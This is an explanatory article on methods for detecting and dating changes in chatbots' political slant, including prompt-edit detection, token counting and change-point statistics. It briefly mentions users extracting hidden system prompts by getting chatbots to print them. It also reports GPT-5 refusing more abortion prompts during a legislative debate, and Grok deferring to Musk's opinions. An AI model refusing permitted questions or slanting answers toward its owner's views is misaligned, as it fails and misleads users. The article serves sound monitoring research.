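Companies can hinder such monitoring, deliberately or not. On 24 September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 when programs accessed it through OpenRouter, which made one-token checks there more expensive. When a company hides a model's reasoning, outsiders may also be unable to see the first word the model writes. Six of the nine developers that Abraham and Bucknall scored have terms of use that restrict benchmarking or could be read as restricting it.

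### New weights or a new system prompt?

None of these tests alone can show what changed. Retraining the model or adding a paragraph to its prompt could produce the same rise in S the next day.

The published detection scores are for changes to weights, so they are also weak evidence of how well the tests catch an edited prompt. A new line in a prompt should shift the probabilities after "x" at least slightly. But if the company's software inserts that line only when a user asks about politics, sending "x" will never trigger it. An edit to the public app's prompt may also not reach the developer interface. In July 2025, monitoring xAI's developer interface would probably have missed the lines that xAI's code was adding to the prompt of the bot on X.

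An outsider can narrow down what changed by running both a coarse test and a sensitive one. *Contagious Fingerprints* (2026) reports that classifiers trained to recognise a model by its style were mostly unaffected by an added system prompt, while tests based on likelihoods were sensitive to the exact set-up. If only the sensitive test shows a change, the company has probably kept the model and changed its prompt, its settings or a small part of its training. If both tests show a change, a different model is more likely.

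A tester who has a candidate prompt can also check whether the service behaves as if it were using that prompt. *Don't Change My View* uses a method called Prompt Detective, which collects answers to the same questions from the service and from the same model running under a known prompt. It converts each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, averages each group and measures how similar the two averages are. It then shuffles the answers between the groups to test whether they differ by more than chance. A tester could use this method to compare the Grok app with the same model running under the prompt that xAI has published. A mismatch would mean that the app has a different prompt, weights or settings. A match is weaker evidence, because the prompts may differ in a line that the questions don't test.

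### Published and extracted prompts

Records of the prompt can show exactly which instructions changed, which statistical tests cannot. xAI began publishing Grok's prompts on GitHub after the "white genocide" episode of May 2025, as Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts* reported. According to xAI, the repository covers both the Grok chat assistant and the bot on X. Each edit is timestamped and shows which lines were added or removed. In July 2025 xAI recorded its line about Musk's opinions and its fix for the surname problem as separate edits, as Willison noted, so a researcher can test each one separately.

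The recorded time of an edit usually comes from the clock of the computer where someone saved it. Because xAI updated the repository by hand, an edit could appear there hours before or days after it took effect. If answers shift on Tuesday and the edit appears on Thursday, the edit may still be the cause.

The published prompt may also differ from the one in use, as the missing lines of July 2025 showed. Many of the files are templates with gaps that the company's software fills when a user asks a question. Two users can therefore get different prompts from the same file, and the text that fills the gaps can change without any edit to the repository.

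Users have built their own record of chatbots' instructions by getting the chatbots to print them. *System Prompts Leaks* is a regularly updated collection that includes prompts from ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok 4.2. Such records can include older prompts than the official ones do. *Grok 3 System Prompt* (2025) reproduces a text dated 4 May 2025, ten days before the "white genocide" edit and before xAI had published any prompts.

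That copy is a poor "before" version because it came from a conversation in Grok's own app, while the edit affected the bot on X. Any difference between the two could reflect the different products rather than a change over time. Like any prompt a chatbot prints, the copy also needs confirmation from other chats, and its date is not the date of the last edit.

### Counting hidden tokens

Developer interfaces charge by the token and report how many tokens each request contained. If a tester sends the single letter "x" and the interface reports 1,240 input tokens, the company added nearly all of them. If the same request comes to 1,310 tokens the next day, the company has probably added about 50 words. The tester can't read those words but can date the edit to within a day. New weights alone would not normally change the count.

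Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues used a similar check to choose which services to monitor, and excluded any that counted a one-letter prompt as more than ten tokens. Convovo's count for Grok was far above ten, so anyone who regularly repeated Convovo's requests could have watched for edits to the instructions.

The instructions can change even if the reported token count stays the same. For example, changing "trust the mainstream media" to "doubt the mainstream media" could reverse an instruction without changing its length. A company might also leave its own text out of the count, and the public apps usually don't show one.

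The count can also jump without any edit to the instructions, because the company added a description of a new tool or changed how it divides text into tokens. In the log-probability study, one service probably changed how it divides text, since the tokens changed but their probabilities did not. To check for that kind of change, a tester can send "x" alone and then "x" with a long saved passage. The difference between the two counts is the length of the passage in tokens, which should stay the same from one test to the next unless the company has changed how it divides text.

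These figures are easy to save and may be hard to recover later. Facchini used old billing records to check which models had answered in September 2025. For three of the four models, the input totals in those records matched the study's own to within a few percent, but OpenAI's usage history no longer went back that far.

### When search cannot be switched off

Some products don't let users turn search off. A tester can then use prompts that don't call for a search, such as requests to complete an invented sentence or sort a list of words, and discard any answer that shows sources. This works less well if the product searches without showing that it did.

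A tester can also study what the model does before it reads any search results, because its first query cannot reflect today's web pages. *AgentProv* (2026) applies MMD to a similar decision, the model's choice of tool for a given task. It scores a pair of choices 1 if they are the same response to the same task and 0 otherwise. A tester could record whether Grok first searches the web, searches X or answers directly, and compare those choices across two dates.

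A shift in these first choices would be evidence that the model or its instructions changed, even in a product that always searches. But the method fails if the company's software runs a search before the model writes anything, because every answer then includes fresh text. It also can't detect an instruction that affects only how the model uses the pages it finds, like the February 2025 line about Musk and Trump.

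### Different versions for different users

A company may send only some requests to a new version. The answers then form a mixture:

P(answer) = (1 − π) × P(answer from old version) + π × P(answer from new version)

*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) estimates π, the share of requests that go to the new version, by finding the value that best fits the observed answers. The method requires earlier samples from both versions, which outsiders seldom have for an unreleased model.

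A substitute model is hard to detect when it handles only a small share of requests. In *API-TAIL* (2026), when a substitute handled 10 percent of requests, a test with 200 samples detected it between 33 and 100 percent of the time, depending on the models and prompts. *Contagious Fingerprints* examined conversations in which another model might take over any turn. After eight turns, the switch was detected about 35 percent of the time when it affected a quarter of turns, and about 79 percent of the time when it affected half.

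Such mixtures can also arise by accident. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues note that faults at Anthropic in 2025 made some of Claude's answers worse, and that nobody identified the faults for weeks, even though at the peak they affected 16 percent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

These methods assume that the company divides traffic by request. If it divides traffic by account, a tester with one account will see only one version, however many questions they ask. When a tenth of accounts have the new version, one account has a 90 percent chance of missing it. With 22 accounts, the chance that all of them miss it falls to about 10 percent (0.9²²). The accounts need similar settings and no saved history, or personalised answers could be mistaken for a second version.

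A gradual release also makes a change harder to date, because different accounts get the new version on different days. *You've Changed* (2025) warns that a model may change while the tester is still collecting a sample. If the tester saves the time and account with every answer, they can later divide the sample and look for the point at which each account switched.

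## How can a monitoring study separate the causes and date each one?

Unpolitical test questions can show that a model or its instructions changed, but not how much the change affected its answers on rent caps. Measuring that requires answers about rent caps from before the change and the pages the chatbot read at the time, which are both hard to recover later. Metaxa and Engler (2026) therefore argue in *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information* for continuous monitoring instead of occasional tests.

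### The daily routine

At about the same hour each day, the researcher puts the same political questions to the chatbot in three ways:

1. with search on, as most users would ask them
2. with search off
3. with search off, but with a set of documents saved on the first day of the study

In the last of these, the frozen-document test, the documents never change, so a lasting shift in the answers has to come from the weights, the system prompt or some other setting at the company. The test can also reveal edits that the search-off test does not, such as an instruction to distrust newspapers.

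The model should receive the saved documents in the same form as ordinary search results. The February 2025 instruction about Musk and Trump applied to search results, and Grok might have ignored it when reading articles that a user had pasted into a question. Programmers can often supply the documents as search results by giving the model a custom search tool that returns the saved pages whatever the query. On the first day, the researcher should compare the answers from this setup with live answers based on the same pages. If they differ much, the setup is a poor substitute for the real product.

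Several sets of saved documents are better than one. If answers based on newspaper articles shift while answers based on X posts stay the same, the company may have changed how the model treats the press.

A monitoring study can also run the search-on questions twice a day to measure ordinary variation, as the Algorithms+Elections Project did in its test of ChatGPT's memory.

With every answer, the researcher saves the time, the account, the model name that the company returned, the search queries, the citations and the number of input tokens. The text of the retrieved pages matters most. If the company doesn't provide it, a program has to download each page within minutes.

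Saving records on this scale is feasible. Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, describes a project that had collected 151,872 answers from seven AI products by late October, along with 1,571,181 citations, or about ten per answer.

The researcher should also keep a diary of dated events, such as news stories, prompt edits and company announcements. An announcement often gives only the latest date on which a change could have happened. On 20 October 2026, OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) reported that voting information from Democracy Works was "now live" in ChatGPT, which doesn't establish the day it went live. Asking ChatGPT about registration deadlines every day might have shown the change earlier.

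### Questions and chatbots for comparison

Some of the questions should have answers with no reason to change. *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (Cen, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) is the full account of MIT's 2024 study. Some of that study's questions depended on the campaign, such as which candidate voters trusted on healthcare. Others were political but concerned the past, such as a candidate's voting record before 2024. Another 32 came from standard tests of mathematics, medicine and general knowledge.

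News should shift only the answers to the campaign questions. If answers about old voting records also shift, the company has probably changed something. If the mathematics answers shift too, the change probably affects much more than politics. For rent caps, a control question might ask what New York City's 1969 rent stabilisation law did. Such controls work best with search off, since a live search could find a new article about an old law.

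Other chatbots provide a further comparison:

excess shift = shift in this chatbot − average shift in the comparison chatbots

If one chatbot moves by 0.20 on the earlier scale from −1 (against rent caps) to +1 (in favour), and three others move by 0.12 on average, the difference of 0.08 equals the effect of its company's own changes only if the news would otherwise have moved all four equally. That is doubtful because Miyazaki and Thompson found little overlap between the models' sources.

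Voting Monitor's *2026 Senate Toss-Ups* is an example of such a comparison. The website put identical voter questions to ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok every day during the midterm campaign and had collected 274,931 answers by early November. It listed the candidates in random order, which avoids the problem with the fixed party list in the Japanese study. At least one chatbot named a different candidate from the others on 42 percent of the questions, so a study has to compare changes in their answers rather than the answers themselves.

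The site also shows why one overall average is not enough, since opposite shifts in two races could cancel out. Compared with the polls, the chatbots leaned Republican in the Senate races in Alaska, Iowa and Maine, but Democratic in Ohio's Senate race and Alaska's race for governor.

A researcher can also keep an open model on a local machine and never update it. Each day, the researcher gives it the pages that the chatbot retrieved and asks it the same questions. If its answers shift, the slant of the pages has probably changed, because the model and the questions have stayed the same. This method tracks only the pages, since the chatbot may respond to them differently.

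Scoring also needs to be consistent throughout the study. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that two grading models, Claude and GPT-5, sometimes scored the same pair of answers differently for even-handedness, apparently because Claude gave more weight to whether the answers were comparable in substance and presentation. If the grader has to change during a study, the researcher should rescore all the earlier answers with the new one.

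### Dividing a shift between two causes

Let B(m, d) be the chatbot's mean slant with model and instructions m and documents d, where 0 stands for before the shift and 1 for after. In an invented case, a chatbot becomes more favourable to rent caps after a company update and a run of news about rising rents:

| | Old documents | New documents |
|---|---|---|
| Old model and instructions | B(0,0) = 0.05 | B(0,1) = 0.12 |
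| New model and instructions | B(1,0) = 0.10 | B(1,1) = 0.25 |

The shift that users see runs from the top left to the bottom right of the table, and it has three parts:

total = B(1,1) − B(0,0) = 0.25 − 0.05 = 0.20

model alone = B(1,0) − B(0,0) = 0.10 − 0.05 = 0.05

documents alone = B(0,1) − B(0,0) = 0.12 − 0.05 = 0.07

interaction = total − model alone − documents alone = 0.20 − 0.05 − 0.07 = 0.08

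The interaction is the part of the effect that appears only when both changes are present. For example, the update might have added an instruction to give more weight to tenants' experiences. If the old pages contained few of these and the new pages contained many, the instruction would have little effect on answers drawn from the old pages but a larger effect on answers drawn from the new ones.

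The 0.08 belongs to neither cause alone. The company could correctly say that its update moved the slant by only 0.05, a quarter of the total, when tested with the old documents. A critic could also correctly say that the update was responsible for 0.13, or 65 percent, because without it the slant would have risen by 0.07 instead of 0.20. Both use the same four numbers, but the company adds the update before the new documents and the critic adds it after them.

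Some analysts would split the interaction equally, which gives 0.09 for the update and 0.11 for the documents. This split is a convention, and no experiment could show that half of the interaction belongs to each cause. Reporting the update (0.05), the documents (0.07) and the interaction (0.08) separately is more informative.

The daily questions with search on give B(0,0) and B(1,1), and the frozen-document test gives B(1,0). B(0,1) is harder to fill because the old version of the chatbot must read the new documents, which is possible only while that version is still available. If the company has withdrawn it, the researcher knows that the update alone accounts for 0.05 of the change, but cannot divide the other 0.15 between the documents and the interaction.

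When a company announces a new model, the researcher should run the old and new versions on the same documents every day until the old one is withdrawn. If only the system prompt changed, replaying the old prompt can sometimes supply the missing comparison. An unannounced change is harder to study because the old version may be gone before anyone notices. The researcher's best chance is then a gradual release, in which some accounts still have the old version.

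### Changed queries or changed pages?

The new documents may differ from the old ones because the web changed or because the chatbot began to search for different things. To separate these, the researcher runs the old queries again on the current web and gives the results to the new version. Continuing the invented case:

| What the new version reads | Mean slant |
|---|---|
| Documents saved before the shift | 0.10 |
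| Results of the old queries on the current web | 0.21 |
| Results of the new queries on the current web | 0.25 |

Changes on the web or in the ranking account for 0.11 of the rise, and the new queries add 0.04. If the company's update caused the new queries, the company also caused that 0.04, even though the queries affected the answer through the documents. The split could again depend on which change is counted first, and nobody can check this by running the new queries on the old web.

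The researcher has to use the same search service as the chatbot, because another one would rank the pages differently. One way to do this is to give the model the exact queries to run, then check the log to confirm that it ran them. Because queries vary from run to run, the researcher should compare many old queries with many new ones.

New queries do not always mean that the company changed the chatbot, since a news story in the first results can change the model's later searches. A study can avoid this problem by comparing the first query of each run.

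Reopening the old web addresses narrows down the possible causes of the 0.11. If a page still has the same text but no longer appears in the results, the index or the ranking has changed, or newer pages have pushed it down. If the text has changed, the publisher edited it.

### Finding the date

Change-point analysis estimates when a series of measurements moved from one level to another. The method tries every possible dividing day. For each one, it calculates the average before and the average after, then adds up the squared distances between the daily figures and the average for their side:

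misfit = Σ (day − average before)² + Σ (day − average after)²

The day with the smallest misfit is the best estimate. Suppose a chatbot's daily mean slant from Monday to Saturday is 0.02, 0.11, 0.04, 0.21, 0.30 and 0.24.

| Last day before the change | Average before | Average after | Misfit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.043 |
| Tuesday | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.041 |
| Wednesday | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.009 |
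| Thursday | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.024 |
| Friday | 0.14 | 0.24 | 0.056 |

The best estimate is that the change came between Wednesday's questions and Thursday's. A real record would be much longer, and the analyst would also check whether randomly shuffling the days produces an equally good split. The analyst should report a range of plausible dates, because the second-best date often fits nearly as well as the best one.

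The researcher dates the shifts in each series separately: the search-on answers, the search-off answers, the frozen-document answers, the queries and the token count. If the frozen-document answers shift on 3 June and the search-on answers shift on both 3 and 10 June, the company probably changed something on 3 June, and new material probably arrived on 10 June. An analysis of the search-on answers alone, limited to one change point, would give a single date, which might fall between the two.

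The method assumes that the slant changes all at once. During a gradual release, the slant rises slowly, and the estimated date may fall well after the first users saw the change.

### How many answers it takes

If single answers have a standard deviation of 0.5, the mean of 100 independent answers has a standard error of 0.5 ÷ √100 = 0.05. For a comparison of D days before the change with D days after it, the standard error of the difference is:

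0.05 × √(2 ÷ D)

With one day of answers on each side of a shift, the standard error of the difference is 0.07. A shift of 0.20 is 2.8 times as large, so a conventional 5 percent test would detect it about 80 percent of the time. Adding a second day on each side makes detection nearly certain. A shift of 0.05 needs about 16 days on each side for the same 80 percent chance, because detecting a shift a quarter as large takes 16 times as many answers.

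Those figures apply when the researcher already has a date to test, such as the night of a known prompt edit. Searching a long record for an unknown date requires a stricter threshold, and so do daily checks for model changes. With a threshold of three standard errors, detecting a shift of 0.05 takes about 30 days on each side of the date.

A small shift is also easier to detect than to date. By a common approximation for long records, the 95 percent range for the date extends about 11 × (daily standard error ÷ shift)² days on either side of the best estimate. With a daily standard error of 0.05, that is less than a day for a shift of 0.20 but 11 days for a shift of 0.05. The resulting range of about three weeks could easily contain a prompt edit, a model update and several news stories.

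The interaction is even harder to measure because it combines four means, each with its own error. With 100 answers per cell, its standard error is 0.10, which is larger than the interaction of 0.08 in the example. Measuring it as reliably as the 0.20 shift would require about 1,200 independent answers per cell.

Real answers are rarely independent. Suppose the 100 daily answers come from 20 questions asked five times each. The lasting differences between questions do not matter here, since the same questions return every day. But if one new article reaches the top of the results for a question, it can move all five answers together. If the day's deviations in answers to the same question have a correlation of 0.3, the 100 answers carry as much information as:

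100 ÷ (1 + 4 × 0.3) ≈ 45 independent answers

The researcher then needs 35 days on each side instead of 16. The article may also stay at the top of the search results all week, so that Tuesday's answers partly repeat Monday's chance deviation. If the correlation between deviations is 0.5 from one day to the next and halves with each further day, the researcher needs about three times as many days, or more than three months on each side.

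Cen and colleagues note that their daily samples were highly correlated and sometimes identical, so treating them as independent would have made their error bars too small.

Metaxa and Engler recommend asking each prompt 15 to 25 times, based on their preliminary research. That makes sense for finding out how a chatbot answers a particular question. But 100 different questions asked once each will usually give more information about the average slant on a subject than five questions asked 20 times each.

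### Reading the results

Different causes should leave different patterns across the daily tests.

| Search on | Search off | Frozen documents | Comparison chatbots | Favoured cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shifts | Steady | Steady | Shift too | A news event or a change on widely read sites |
| Shifts | Steady | Steady | Steady | New queries, new search settings or a site that only this chatbot reads |
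| Shifts | Steady | Shifts | Steady | A new instruction about how to treat sources |
| Shifts | Shifts | Shifts | Steady | New weights or a new instruction about opinions |
| Shifts | Shifts | Shifts less than with live search | Shift a little | A company change and a news event together |
| Shifts | Shifts | Shifts | Shift equally | A fault in the monitoring, such as a new scoring model |

A study can call a result steady only if it collected enough answers to detect a shift. After three days of questions, a flat search-off line rules out a shift of 0.20 but is very weak evidence against one of 0.05.

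The causes are hardest to separate when a prompt edit and a news event fall on the same day, as in the earlier example of the owner who complained on a Monday. Change-point analysis gives both the same date, and collecting more answers per day would not separate them. If the answers with search off shift, the researcher learns that the company changed something, but not how much that change contributed to the shift with search on.

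The problem is worse if the edit concerned sources. Suppose the company told its model that night to give more weight to newspapers. The search-off answers would stay the same, and the comparison chatbots would shift because of the news. Without frozen documents, the result would look like the first row of the table, and the researcher would wrongly clear the company. Frozen documents could reveal the edit if the saved set included newspaper articles. Even then, the researcher would need the old version to separate the effect of the news from its interaction with the edit.

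### MIT's election studies

Cen and colleagues at MIT came close to this design in 2024. From 23 July to 12 November, they questioned eight models without search and four with it. Three of the four were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.0 Pro, each connected to Google, and the team also ran these three without search. The fourth was a Perplexity model with its own search. Each day the team also saved Google's results for the same questions.

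Kulp (2025) reports in *MIT researchers studied 16 million election-related AI responses* that the project collected more than 16 million answers. It cost the researchers about $33,500, plus $11,300 in credits from OpenAI and Google, or about 0.3 cents per answer in total.

To look for changes, Cen and colleagues converted each answer into a list of 384 numbers that represents its meaning, then measured its distance from the average answer to the same question. GPT-4o's answers shifted at the beginning of October. They had requested the model by its general name, "gpt-4o", which began to point to a newer version between 2 and 3 October, so the method dated a known update to within about a day.

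Several Claude and GPT models also shifted on 3 September, and the researchers found no update that explained it. The shift in Claude 3.5 Sonnet is especially puzzling because the team had requested a fixed, dated version without search. The team's Perplexity queries moved to a different version of Perplexity's model on the same day, so the team may have updated its own software then. Gemini did not shift, which counts against a fault affecting every model. Saving the exact text sent to each model, along with the token counts, would help settle such questions.

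Around 11 to 12 October, GPT-4o's answers shifted when it used search but not when it didn't. The shift could reflect a change in the results Google returned or in how the model used them. Giving the model September's search results again would have helped to distinguish these two causes.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet did the reverse, shifting without search while the version with search seemed steady. Cen and colleagues traced this to their 128-token limit on every answer, which cut off many of the answers with search before the model had finished restating the question. These fragments resembled each other from day to day, which made the chatbot look more stable than it was.

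The distance measure is also poorly suited to dating slant because it shows that answers changed, but not whether they moved left or right. It can even miss a large shift if the change came halfway through the study, on about 17 September. The answers before and after would then be roughly equally far from the overall average, and the line would stay flat. Comparing each answer with the average of the first two weeks would avoid this.

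MIT's 2026 project, the LLM Election Observatory, put the same set of questions to chatbots every few days (Abazorius, 2026, *Q&A*). The researchers varied the location, party and identity of the imagined user. One question on the project's public dashboard is about the debate over technology regulation "prior to 2026", so the project seems to have kept the earlier study's controls. CNN's *What AI chatbots are saying about the midterms* says the project tracks how chatbots source their information, which suggests that at least some answers used search.

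The Observatory's rounds are several days apart, so it can date a sudden shift only to the interval between two rounds. Hsu's *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User* reports that the researchers said it was too early to draw definite conclusions about bias and that they were still developing their statistical methods.

Metaxa and Engler's project, AI Watchman, tests chatbots on hundreds of subjects every week. In September 2025, it found that GPT-5 refused more prompts about abortion while the Texas legislature was debating a bill on abortion medication. Refusals returned to normal a week later. Metaxa and Engler suggest that such changes may reflect a company's internal decisions, but accept that their data cannot prove it. If refusals had also risen with search off, news coverage of the bill could not have been the only cause. Because the tests are weekly,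 a rise that lasts a week may also appear in only one round of questions.

### One-off tests and company evaluations

A single test cannot date a shift, however many questions it includes. The *Washington Post* tested Grok in June 2026 and Convovo tested it in October, but they used different questions, so comparing their results cannot show whether Grok moved right over the summer. The *Post*'s test could still serve as a baseline if somebody repeated it with the same questions, scoring and search setting.

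OpenAI and Anthropic have tests they could run on every new model version. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) uses about 500 prompts on 100 topics, each covered from five political perspectives. A version of GPT-5 scores the answers from 0 to 1 for five kinds of bias, such as presenting political opinions as the model's own or covering one side more fully. The GPT-5 models scored about 30 percent lower than the older GPT-4o and o3, which means less bias by this measure.

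OpenAI left web search out of the evaluation because search involves "separate systems for retrieval and source selection". This makes the result easier to attribute to the model, but the evaluation misses any changes caused by retrieval. The score also measures the amount of bias, not its direction, so a model that moved from a left-wing lean to an equally strong right-wing one could keep the same score. Because GPT-5 graded models from its own family, it may have given higher scores to answers written in its own style.

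OpenAI also estimated that less than 0.01 percent of all ChatGPT responses show any sign of political bias. Since few conversations involve politically slanted questions, that figure could stay almost unchanged even if the answers to those questions shifted considerably.

Anthropic's test gives a model the same subject from opposing sides. In an example from eWeek's *Anthropic*, one prompt asks for an argument that the Affordable Care Act strengthens healthcare, and the other for an argument that it weakens it. The test then measures whether both get equally detailed and engaged answers. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) lists the results from November 2025:

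| Model | Even-handedness |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 | 66% |

Grok 4's high score shows how much a model's score depends on the question. Paired prompts would probably not have revealed its tendency to look up Musk's opinions, because they request arguments for each side and never the model's own view. A chatbot can argue well for and against rent caps and still favour one side when a user asks what it thinks.

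These headline figures also give each model a single score rather than separate scores with and without search. Yet Anthropic named web search in its 2026 election plans as a way for Claude to give voters up-to-date information. Repeating the paired prompts with search on would show whether Claude is equally even-handed when it relies on slanted pages.

According to Fortune (2025), Anthropic had also rewritten Claude's system prompt to discourage unsolicited political opinions and persuasive rhetoric. A high score under the new prompt does not show what effect the rewrite had, since the model might have scored as well under the old one. Anthropic could measure that effect by running the same model with both prompts on the same day. Developers that keep their retired models and prompts can also give an old version today's documents to measure B(0,1), long after outsiders can no longer do so.
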